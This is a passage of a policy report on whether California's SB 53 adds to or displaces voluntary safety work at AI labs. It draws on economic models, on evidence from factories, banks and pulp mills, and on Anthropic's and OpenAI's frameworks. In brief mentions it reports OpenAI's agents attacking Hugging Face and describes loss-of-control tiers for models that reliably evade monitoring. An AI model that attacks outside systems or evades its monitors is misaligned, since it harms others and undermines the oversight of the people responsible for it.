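If a good reputation is still worth 30, the careful lab has to go 15 units beyond the legal minimum, so it does more than it did without the law. If people assume that any lab that obeys the law is safe enough, a reputation is worth less and the careful lab cuts back. It cuts back even more if the law requires everything that outsiders can see. In all three cases, the two labs together do more than they did without the law, because the careless one now has to do something.

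Labs can still stand out on safety in many ways, such as outside testing or an optional audit under SB 813. The assumption that enough people care about safety is more doubtful. A business buying a coding assistant may care mostly about price and quality. Safety researchers choosing an employer are more likely to care about safety, and labs compete hard to hire them.

Economists de Bettignies and Robinson describe a less flattering version of this motive. In their model, employees value the chance to correct social problems through their work, and the company captures part of that value. A company may therefore lobby for bad rules and then profit from doing better than they require. A lab that behaved this way would do a lot of impressive voluntary work above a legal minimum that it had helped keep weak, so comparing its practices with the law would make it look better than it deserved.

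### Predictions compared

The table gives the main effect each model predicts. Some of the predicted additions to safety are partial, because total safety can rise even when one company cuts back.

| Model and type of rule | Adds safety work if | Replaces voluntary work if | Has no effect if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues: minimum for the specialist only | It is above the unregulated level of safety | It is slightly below that level | It is far below that level |
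| Laufer and colleagues: minimum for the general developer only | It is above what the developer already does, but still affordable | Never | It is at or below what the developer already does |
| Tsoy: minimum for the finished product | It is above the businesses' own target | Never | It is at or below that target |
| Tsoy: minimum for the provider | It is above the businesses' own target, but still affordable | It is above what the provider already does but no higher than that target | It is at or below what the provider already does |
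| Han and colleagues: penalties for everyone who cuts corners | The risk is low or moderate and the penalty is large | Never | The risk is so high that developers are already careful, or the penalty is too small |
| Han and colleagues: optional promises with penalties for breaking them | The risk is moderate and the penalty is large | Never | The risk is low, or so high that developers are already careful |
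| Maxwell and colleagues: a law that companies had tried to prevent | It requires more than they already did, or makes a stricter law easier to pass | It is weak and ends the threat of a stricter law | It is weak and the threat stays the same |
| Signalling: effect on a careful lab | People still reward extra care and the lab can show more of it | People treat compliance as enough, or there is nothing more to show | Every lab already did what the law requires |

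## What happened to voluntary effort when other industries were regulated?

The formal models show how a legal minimum could add to voluntary effort or replace it, but not how large either effect would be. Researchers have measured some of these effects by following factories and banks as the rules changed.

### Factories that had to write their own plans

The closest parallel to SB 53 is a group of laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. These laws, a form of management-based regulation, required each manufacturing plant to review its production processes and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. In Massachusetts, a plant had to write a plan but could decide not to carry it out. SB 53 is stricter in that respect, because large labs must follow the frameworks they write.

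*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not, which was possible because only some states had these laws. The data covered just over 31,000 plants and came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release.

The plants without a planning duty provide an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Suppose plants in states with a law cut their releases from 100 tons to 60, while similar plants elsewhere went from 100 to 75. The law's estimated effect is then 15 tons of the 40-ton cut, because the similar plants cut 25 tons without it.

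Bennear found that total releases fell more at plants with a planning duty. Those plants were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a product or process so that it creates less toxic waste.

The finding on source reduction is more informative about displacement. If a law requires only a plan, any prevention work that follows is voluntary, so an increase in that work is crowding in. Some managers may have found cheap improvements once they had to look for them. A lab might likewise find a serious problem if writing the internal-use section of its framework led someone to check who can run an unreleased model overnight.

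Estimating a displacement rate from this result would require knowing how much work the plans took and what else the plants gave up. A plant could have moved staff from worker safety to chemical planning, and the inventory would show only the improvement in chemicals. The gain might also shrink over time, since plants will probably find the easiest improvements when they write their first plan. The 14 states chose to pass these laws, and if they also had tougher inspectors or more active campaigners than other states, their plants might have improved faster even without the laws.

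Reporting rules can also make pollution appear to fall more than it did. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* summarizes a study of Massachusetts from the same research project as Bennear's paper. Plants there have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. A plant that drops just below that amount can stop reporting, so its recorded releases fall to zero even if its real releases have barely changed. Up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have come from this effect. When the researchers sorted plants into four groups by reported releases, the thresholds could put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time.

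Developers could stay just below SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds in the same way. Counts of published frameworks or reported incidents would then reflect some changes in who has to report, as well as changes in safety.

Later research also found that state and federal pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years. According to an earlier version of the same work, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, the results depend on the type of programme and on whether regulators can verify what plants report. The finding about verification is a warning for SB 53, which gives the state little means of checking a lab's account of its own work.

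Like Coglianese and Lazer, Stavins and Miller expect management-based rules to work best where firms differ a lot and the risk is hard to measure. They add two conditions, both of which frontier AI meets: a regulator would need a great deal of information to write ordinary rules, and nobody is sure how large the risk is. A risk that is hard to measure beforehand is usually hard to measure afterwards too, so the conditions that favour this kind of law also make it hard to tell whether it worked.

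### Banks that already held more capital than the law required

The data on displacement are much better in banking, because supervisors record both how much capital each bank must have and how much it actually has. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that weights risky business loans more heavily than safe mortgages.

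Most banks hold more capital than regulators require. A bank with a capital ratio of 16% and a requirement of 10% has a voluntary buffer of six percentage points. The buffer protects it from breaching the requirement after a bad quarter and from having to raise money at short notice, which is expensive.

If the requirement rises by one point, the bank can leave its total capital alone and let the buffer shrink to five points, raise its total to 17% and keep the whole buffer, or do something in between. Bridges, Gregory and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of capital requirements on bank lending*, measured how British banks responded. British supervisors set a separate, confidential requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time. The data cover 53 banking groups between 1990 and 2011 and include 253 requirement changes of more than a tenth of a point, 143 of them increases.

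The researchers related each bank's capital ratio to its earlier requirements and ratios. They allowed for lasting differences between banks and for events, such as a recession, that affected all banks in the same quarter. When the requirement rose by one point, the average bank's capital ratio was 0.41 points higher after one year and 0.95 points higher after three.

The one-year figure converts into a displacement rate as follows, using round numbers close to the averages in the study:

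1. The bank holds 16% against a requirement of 10%, so its buffer is 6 points.
2. The requirement rises to 11%. A year later the bank holds 16.41%, compared with the 16% it would have held otherwise.
3. Its buffer is now 16.41 − 11 = 5.41 points, so it has lost 0.59 points of voluntary capital.
4. The law requires 1 more point, so the displacement rate is 0.59 ÷ 1 = 0.59.

After three years, the bank holds 16.95% capital, its buffer is 5.95 percentage points, and the rate is only 0.05. Banks first met the higher requirement partly with capital they already had, then rebuilt most of what they had used. If labs behave the same way, a study of SB 53's first year would overstate how much voluntary effort the law displaces in the long run.

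The estimates are uncertain. Bridges and colleagues' 68% confidence intervals convert to displacement rates of 0.32 to 0.84 after one year and −0.54 to 0.62 after three, so the three-year result is compatible with either substantial displacement or crowding in. They also acknowledge that their method does not rule out other explanations. For example, supervisors might have raised a bank's requirements because they were worried about its loans, and the bank might have raised capital because it shared their worries.

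#### Was the buffer lost or only relabelled?

The extra point that the calculation treats as new isn't new under the stricter definition used earlier for labs. A bank that already holds 16% can meet an 11% requirement without adding any capital. The higher requirement only relabels one point of its old buffer as mandatory, and the extra 0.41 points are voluntary.

Which count makes more sense depends on what the buffer was for. A bank can use its voluntary buffer to absorb losses without breaking any rule, but not capital it needs to meet the minimum. When some of the buffer becomes mandatory, the bank loses room for error even though its total capital is unchanged. Regulators have tried to avoid this by making some requirements "usable", meaning that banks may dip into the capital in bad times. But *What are banks' actual capital targets?* (Couaillier, 2023) found that the targets banks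 announce to investors respond in much the same way to usable and strict requirements.

Safety tests differ from the bank case because a test for bioweapons knowledge gives a lab the same information whether or not the law requires it. The stricter count is therefore the right one for most safety work, and a bank-style rate of 0.59 would make a law look worse than it was.

#### Other estimates

*The impact of changes in bank capital requirements* (Raja, 2022) studied 606 changes in requirements for British banks and building societies from 1989 to 2013. On average, a one-point rise in the requirement led to a half-point rise in the capital ratio. But when increases and decreases were analysed separately, banks lowered their ratios after a decrease and did not raise them after an increase. They met higher requirements by using up their buffers, the capital they already held above the requirement.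 This implies a displacement rate near 1 for increases alone.

An older study that Bridges and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern, estimating that British banks raised their capital by about half of an increase in requirements but cut it by only a fifth of a decrease. The difference matters for proposals to override the state AI laws. Labs that behaved like Raja's banks would add little when a law took effect and cut back when Congress overrode it, while labs that behaved like the banks in the older study would keep most of the work they had added.

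In the cleanest comparison, *The impact of capital requirements on bank capital* (Albertazzi, Ponte Marques and colleagues, 2025) found that euro-area banks offset about half of a higher requirement by cutting the capital they held voluntarily beyond what was required. Banks with weaker balance sheets offset more, especially those with many loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. Regulators require extra capital from banks whose collapse would do wide damage, and the paper compared banks just above the threshold for that requirement with banks just below it. The two groups should closely resemble each other apart from the extra requirement.

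That pattern fits the earlier argument that SB 53 could displace more safety work at a newly covered developer with few safety staff than at a leading lab.

In *Banks' Capital Surplus and the Impact of Additional Capital Requirements*, Malovaná (2017) studied seven Czech banks whose capital requirements had risen because of new rules. A one-point increase in requirements raised their capital ratios by about 0.1 points at first and 0.6 points in the long run. The displacement rates in the table count the whole extra point as new, so they include relabelling.

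| Study | Banks | Rise in capital ratio per extra point required | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues, after one year | 53 UK banking groups | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Bridges and colleagues, after three years | 53 UK banking groups | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Raja, increases and decreases together | UK banks and building societies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Albertazzi and colleagues | Euro-area banks | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
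| Malovaná, at first | 7 Czech banks | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Malovaná, in the long run | 7 Czech banks | 0.6 | 0.4 |

None of these average rates is above 1, so a higher requirement did not lower the average bank's capital ratio in any of the studies.

#### A better ratio without more capital

A bank can raise its capital ratio without adding capital. The ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. The bank can reach 11% by adding €1 billion of capital or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to about €91 billion.

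Malovaná found that the Czech banks relied heavily on the second method. Their average risk weight fell by about 0.6 points soon after a one-point increase in the requirement, and by 1.4 points in the long run. A bank can lower its average risk weight by moving money into safer loans, which makes it safer. But larger banks often set risk weights with their own models, so they may also lower the average by rating the same loans as less risky. Malovaná did not separate the two effects but thought the move to safer assets had probably mattered more.

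British banks changed in a similar way. Raja found that before the 2008 financial crisis they responded to new requirements mainly by changing how much capital they held and how much they lent, but that after it they mainly changed how risky their assets were. In *The economic effects of changes to bank capital regulation*, D'Amario, De-Ramon and Francis (2026) also conclude that British banks mostly reduce risk-weighted assets instead of raising new equity.

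AI labs have even more freedom to judge their own risks. If a model comes close to a threshold that would require expensive safeguards, the lab can add the safeguards anyway or find reasons to conclude that the model falls just short. The framework would look the same in both cases, and the lab might run as many tests as before.

#### Do voluntary buffers survive?

Bridges and colleagues found that banks rebuilt their buffers within about four years of an increase in capital requirements. Juselius (2025) examined a longer period, using 68 quarters of data on 17 American and 17 euro-area banks, but found that the buffers banks aimed to hold declined after the financial crisis, especially at banks whose requirements rose more. A summary of the research, *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance*, describes this as a conscious choice to accept a greater risk of breaching the rules. It also suggests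 that banks try not to stand out from one another in how they manage capital.

Even so, British banks still hold capital buffers of about 2% of risk-weighted assets above their requirements, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in December 2025. Reputation is probably part of the reason. Couaillier found that banks aim for higher capital ratios in bad times, apparently to show investors that they are solvent. The careful lab in the signalling example similarly does extra work when people reward it.

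A bank has strong reasons to keep its capital ratio well above the required minimum, since supervisors see the ratio regularly and a breach can frighten investors. A lab that barely keeps the promises in its safety framework faces much less scrutiny, and the penalty for breaking them is small, so labs may have less reason than banks to rebuild a margin they have used up.

### Pulp mills under similar rules

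Some companies keep doing more than the law requires while others stop at the minimum, and averages don't explain why. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2005) looked for reasons at 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington state and Georgia. The mills made similar products and posed similar dangers to nearby air and water but operated under different governments.

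Over about three decades, tighter regulation and political pressure brought large improvements at the mills and narrowed the differences between them. Most mills also did more than the law required in several ways, so voluntary work continued as the legal minimum rose. But differences in regulation did not explain the remaining differences in performance.

Kagan and colleagues attribute those differences mainly to pressure from local communities and campaigners, and to mill managers' attitudes. Some managers did what the permit required, while others looked for improvements before anyone asked. Economic pressure limited how much even these managers could spend.

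In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton call the first of these influences a mill's "social licence", meaning the conditions the public sets for tolerating it. They describe how angry neighbours can damage a company's reputation and can also get regulators to enforce existing rules or tighten the mill's permit. Laws can in turn give the public more leverage over the mill.

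SB 53 might do that by making labs publish their frameworks and risk summaries. But people who live near a pulp mill can smell it and may notice dead fish in the river, while chatbot users have no comparable way to notice that the developer has stopped testing for cyberattack skills. Public pressure on labs therefore depends on people who can interpret technical documents.

The researchers studied 14 mills, few enough to examine each one closely but too few to separate the possible causes with much confidence. For instance, good managers may also be better at getting on with the neighbours. The study also had no unregulated mills for comparison, so it can't show how much voluntary work the mills would have done without tighter rules.

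In a much larger study of the same industry, Gray and Shadbegian followed about 150 American pulp and paper mills from 1991 to 2009, a period that includes a specific, binding federal rule on toxic releases issued in 1998. The government had predicted a 99% cut in chloroform, and the mills achieved almost exactly that. Cuts in toxic air pollutants were smaller than predicted and not always statistically significant. A regulator can get large cuts when it can name and measure the substance it wants removed, but SB 53 had no equivalent substance to target.

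### When did companies keep their promises?

A company can adopt a policy and then ignore it. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when commitments to self-regulate lead to better conduct. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Companies made these commitments under a federal programme that reduces penalties for those that find, report and correct their own violations.

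Facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

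Regular inspection and direct threats therefore seem to have had opposite effects. Inspection may make it harder for companies to neglect a promise, while a threat may bring in companies that promise only to avoid trouble. A threat might also weaken a company's sense that it is acting responsibly by choice, as the fine may have done to parents in the day-care study. The data fit either explanation, and facilities that volunteered without a threat may have had better managers from the start.

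Short and Toffel's results are encouraging about some AI labs but discouraging about the present law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies before any state could penalize them for not having one, so they resemble the facilities that made promises without being threatened. The legal duty to publish a framework matters most for developers that had been reluctant, but the results give most reason to doubt those developers' promises. The facilities were also inspected, and no state yet sends inspectors into AI labs. The evaluators proposed in California's AB 1 would come much closer to the kind of surveillance under which facilities tended to keep their promises.

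Other evidence suggests that voluntary effort depends partly on the law. Innes and Sam (2008) studied 33/50, a voluntary programme in which the federal government asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. They found signs that companies cut pollution in response to enforcement, to deter boycotts and to head off stricter regulation, but no sign that they did it to win environmentally minded customers.

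This supports the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies restrain themselves to prevent a law. It also weakens the idea that labs will do extra safety work to attract customers, although they may still do it to recruit staff. If AI labs have the same motives, a voluntary safety policy from 2023 was partly a response to the prospect of regulation. Anyone who assumes a lab would have adopted that policy without that prospect will overestimate how much voluntary effort a law could displace.

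### A safety case that missed the danger

Compliance can also fail badly when people complete the required documents without thinking hard about the danger. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

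The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that identifies a system's hazards and argues that the system is acceptably safe. Like a lab's framework, it came from the people responsible for the system, not from an outside regulator's list of measures. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence a few years before the accident, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

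Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It failed to identify the danger that fuel could reach a very hot air duct inside the aircraft. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left a large share of the hazards unresolved, and QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, had not done so properly.

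Haddon-Cave's inquiry had documents and witnesses, so it could establish who assessed the hazards, what they overlooked and who approved the result. It could also show that the safety case was a missed chance to find a fault that might have been fixed. His account is therefore good evidence that a safety document can create false confidence, even when an outside adviser is involved.

The 2006 crash of an RAF Nimrod is weak evidence that the duty to write a safety case displaced better work. The aircraft's dangerous design was much older than its safety case, and engineers had failed to deal with it in the years when nobody had to write one. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, also blamed budget cuts and years of reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, which could have weakened safety work under any set of rules. One accident isn't enough to separate these causes. Haddon-Cave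 wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate them on the main risks.

The Nimrod case is most relevant to Illinois's compliance audits. The act's independence rules would not prevent a similar failure, because even an entirely independent auditor can do a superficial job.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Only a handful of companies are large frontier developers, and California's law covers all of them from the same date, so there is no similar group of unregulated labs to compare them with. Bennear, by contrast, could compare thousands of plants that had a planning duty with thousands that did not. A small sample can still be useful. Malovaná studied only seven banks, but had quarterly figures for them going back as far as 2002, and their requirements changed by different amounts. No such series exists for labs, and a change of chief executive or a shortage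 of cash at one lab could hide the effect of a law.

AI safety methods change quickly, which makes a lab's effort hard to compare over time. Gray and Shadbegian could compare 1991 with 2009 because a pound of chloroform was the same thing in both years. A test of an AI model can become useless within months, once every new model gets nearly all the answers right. If a lab drops that test after a law takes effect, it may be cutting safety work or replacing an outdated method with a better one, and a count of tests would fall in either case. The bank studies also found that buffers took years to recover. If a lab's safety effort took as long to recover, the lab might by then be doing different work on different models.

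AI safety has no common unit of measurement, so a displacement rate of 0.5 in banking gives no reason to expect 0.5 in AI. Researchers could measure factory pollution in pounds and bank capital as a percentage, and even then companies improved their figures by crossing a reporting threshold or lowering a risk weight. In AI, staff-weeks measure effort, and a published test result measures one ability of one model under certain conditions. Neither can be added up to show how much catastrophic risk a lab has prevented.

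## What have labs changed since California's law took effect?

AI safety work has no common measure, so the best public evidence of SB 53's effect is what labs published before and after it took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most complete public records. Each wrote a new document to comply with the law and kept its older voluntary policy. Anthropic also rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its best-known promise. SB 53 explains some of these changes, but others have causes that predate the law or come from outside California.

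| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework and stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk |
| September 29, 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | A watchdog group accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex |
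| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| November 16, 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the attack |

### One policy becomes two

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents.

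In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that much of the framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", so by the company's own account much of it is existing practice under a new label. Anthropic had a reason to make compliance sound easy, because it asked Congress to pass a similar law in the same announcement. It may also have found gaps while writing the framework, as some chemical plants apparently did when state laws required them to plan, and it would have had little reason to disclose them. But nothing Anthropic said in December 2025 points to a large amount of new safety work.

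Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it said would reflect its view of best practice "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Two months later, the policy covered less than the law on some subjects, which the words "otherwise differs" allow.

OpenAI made the same split on May 28, 2026. In a post, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes one difference between the two. It covers models that meet the law's computing thresholds, whereas the Preparedness Framework has no such threshold. OpenAI could therefore apply its voluntary policy to a dangerous model trained with too little computing power for SB 53 to cover it.

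SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from January 1, almost five months before this one appeared. OpenAI probably relied on its Preparedness Framework in the meantime. When the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53, OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the Preparedness Framework but did not dispute that the framework was binding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

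If that is right, the split changed what California can enforce. From January to May, OpenAI risked a penalty for breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework. Since May, it has named the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that counts under the California law, so a departure from the Preparedness Framework alone now looks much harder to penalize, as with Anthropic's voluntary policy. The state could still argue that the two frameworks belong together, since OpenAI says they jointly describe its practices.

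A lab's lawyers might prefer to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework so that fewer of its promises are enforceable. A more ordinary explanation is that a voluntary policy is easier to revise when it is separate from the document regulators read. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026. If the policy had also been its legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for each material change within 30 days. This would not have been much of a burden, though, because Anthropic already publishes a list of changes with every version.

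Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also had safety policies before SB 53 took effect, and all four are among the twelve companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (Microsoft's policy has the same name as OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework.) These companies could have met part of their new duty by relabelling their existing policies. METR's list doesn't show what any of the four added, removed or rewrote for California, so the account of what labs changed rests mainly on two companies that had published detailed policies since 2023.

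### Which risks do the documents cover?

The two labs' voluntary policies and legal documents cover different risks, although they overlap.

| Lab | Voluntary policy | Legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

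Harmful manipulation is the oddest entry. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before any state had passed a frontier safety law. Thirteen months later, it restored the subject in its legal document, which defines harmful manipulation to include influence operations and election interference.

California's law, SB 53, does not explain the return of manipulation as a listed risk. An election campaign run by bots would not normally meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. When Anthropic announced the framework it wrote for the same law, it did not list manipulation among the risks.

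The EU's Code of Practice explains the choice of risks in OpenAI's legal document. The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's document covers the same four, and OpenAI uses it as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires.

The change, which European law prompted, looks like an addition because OpenAI brought back manipulation, a risk it had voluntarily stopped tracking. But the addition is limited. OpenAI divides its other three risks into tiers of increasing danger and has no tiers for manipulation, which it calls "exploratory". It says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. If OpenAI was already watching for influence operations before May, the new section mostly relabels that work.

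Much of the document's structure also seems to come from Europe. In August 2025, METR (2025) updated a template for safety frameworks that it had drawn mainly from the EU Code. The template covers, in order, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and taking safety and security measures. OpenAI's document follows nearly the same order. It came out about two months before EU enforcement began in August 2026, so its timing fits the European deadline better than the Californian one. OpenAI would probably have written most of it even if SB 53 had never passed.

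A few of OpenAI's promises are explicitly stronger in Europe. OpenAI says it will consider every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models. For models subject to the EU AI Act, it also promises to update the report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. It promises a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU Code, but does not mention such a plan for California.

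### When would a lab hold back a model?

OpenAI's legal document says that a model "is not deployed" if its remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, unless extra safeguards bring them down to those levels. OpenAI must also record why it considers the risks acceptable and what might later make that reasoning fail.

This is firmer than it could have been, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Before release, it runs quick tests to see whether a model might have reached a new tier, then weighs other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes taken the more cautious option of treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A less cautious company could follow the same procedure and reach the opposite conclusion.

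The tiers give some idea of how much discretion is left:

- For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.
- For cyberattacks, the second tier includes a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The third includes one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help.
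- For loss of control, the second tier describes a model that works about as well as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. OpenAI warns that, apart from self-improvement, these tiers may change substantially.

OpenAI's older voluntary policy also tied stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, so the condition on deployment is mostly an existing promise, though breaking it now has a legal consequence.

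Anthropic's current voluntary policy, by contrast, has no general rule that stops a release. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. If their case for doing so depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also approve. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

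By mid-2026, OpenAI's legal document had a stricter condition for deployment than Anthropic's voluntary policy. That makes it hard to assume that voluntary policies are ambitious and legal documents are the bare minimum. The stricter condition may also reflect Europe's influence more than California's, because deciding whether risks are acceptable is a central part of METR's EU-based template.

Anthropic, however, commits to more outside review than OpenAI does. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from external experts, including independent evaluators, but its legal document does not promise to. This satisfies SB 53, which only requires a lab to describe how it uses outside assessors. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and whose public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial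 interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their criticisms within 30 days.

That review goes well beyond California's requirements, but the threshold for requiring it is so high that it may not apply for some time. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that none of its current models required the review, although it was already running pilots. In April, it slightly strengthened the promise by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report.

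### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

Version 3.0, published eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, removed that language. It also turned some former commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. These included protecting model weights from theft by hostile governments and, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, arguing in writing that the risks of automated AI research were acceptable.

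At first glance, the law seems to have replaced a voluntary commitment, since Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise after the law took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic listed SB 53 among the old policy's successes and wrote that it had set out to encourage this kind of transparency requirement. A company that thinks its policy has achieved its political purpose may see less need to keep the policy strict.

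But Anthropic gave three other reasons for the change:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. It couldn't show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
- **Politics had turned against regulation.** Anthropic had hoped that a company crossing a danger threshold would prompt governments to act. In its view federal safety discussions had made little progress.
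- **One company could not meet the higher requirements.** Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the strongest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's reasons did not include SB 53 making the promise unnecessary. Its complaint about politics suggests the opposite, since it wanted governments to do more. A law that made its rivals take similar precautions might have let it keep the promise.

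The policy's history also suggests that the pause was weakening before SB 53. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how an escape clause changed. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

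Anthropic's list of revisions to the policy includes other changes from the same period. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to run frequent tests instead of improving them. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Comparing only December 2025 with February 2026 would miss this trend and overstate the law's effect.

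Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite but has said he was not speaking for Anthropic, says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. He says the main aim was to correct design flaws. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development while its rivals continued, so staff felt pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

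His account is also the best inside evidence that a firm promise can both add to safety work and displace some of it. He believes that Anthropic built much stronger defences against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) than it would have without the policy. Those defences needed help from teams with other priorities, and the policy made them cooperate. But he worries that the policy focused security work too much on the theft of model weights and too little on routine improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack.

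Neither effect involved a law. The multitask problem can therefore arise whenever a company makes one part of its safety work more prominent than the rest, whether or not a regulator asks it to, so dropping a promise might free people for more useful work. Karnofsky designed the change, so he had an obvious interest in presenting it this way, and outsiders can't see what people did with the freed time.

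Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also say that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard; the change concerns safeguards for future models.

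The loss of the pause therefore looks mostly unrelated to SB 53. The law may not have displaced any actual safety work so far, because the pause promise had not yet required Anthropic to stop anything. The law could still have substituted for the promise if it made the change easier to defend, for example by letting Anthropic point to a binding framework when critics complained. In December, Anthropic had said the law would stop labs from quietly abandoning transparency practices. Anthropic made this change openly, with a long explanation, but it had explained earlier changes too. SB 53 lets a lab weaken even the framework the law requires if it gives public notice, so the law did little to prevent the change.

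### Where did nuclear and cyber risks go?

Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy. Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not explain why. They suggest it may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale it worries about. They add that cyber operations had only been a capability under active assessment, never a formal category.

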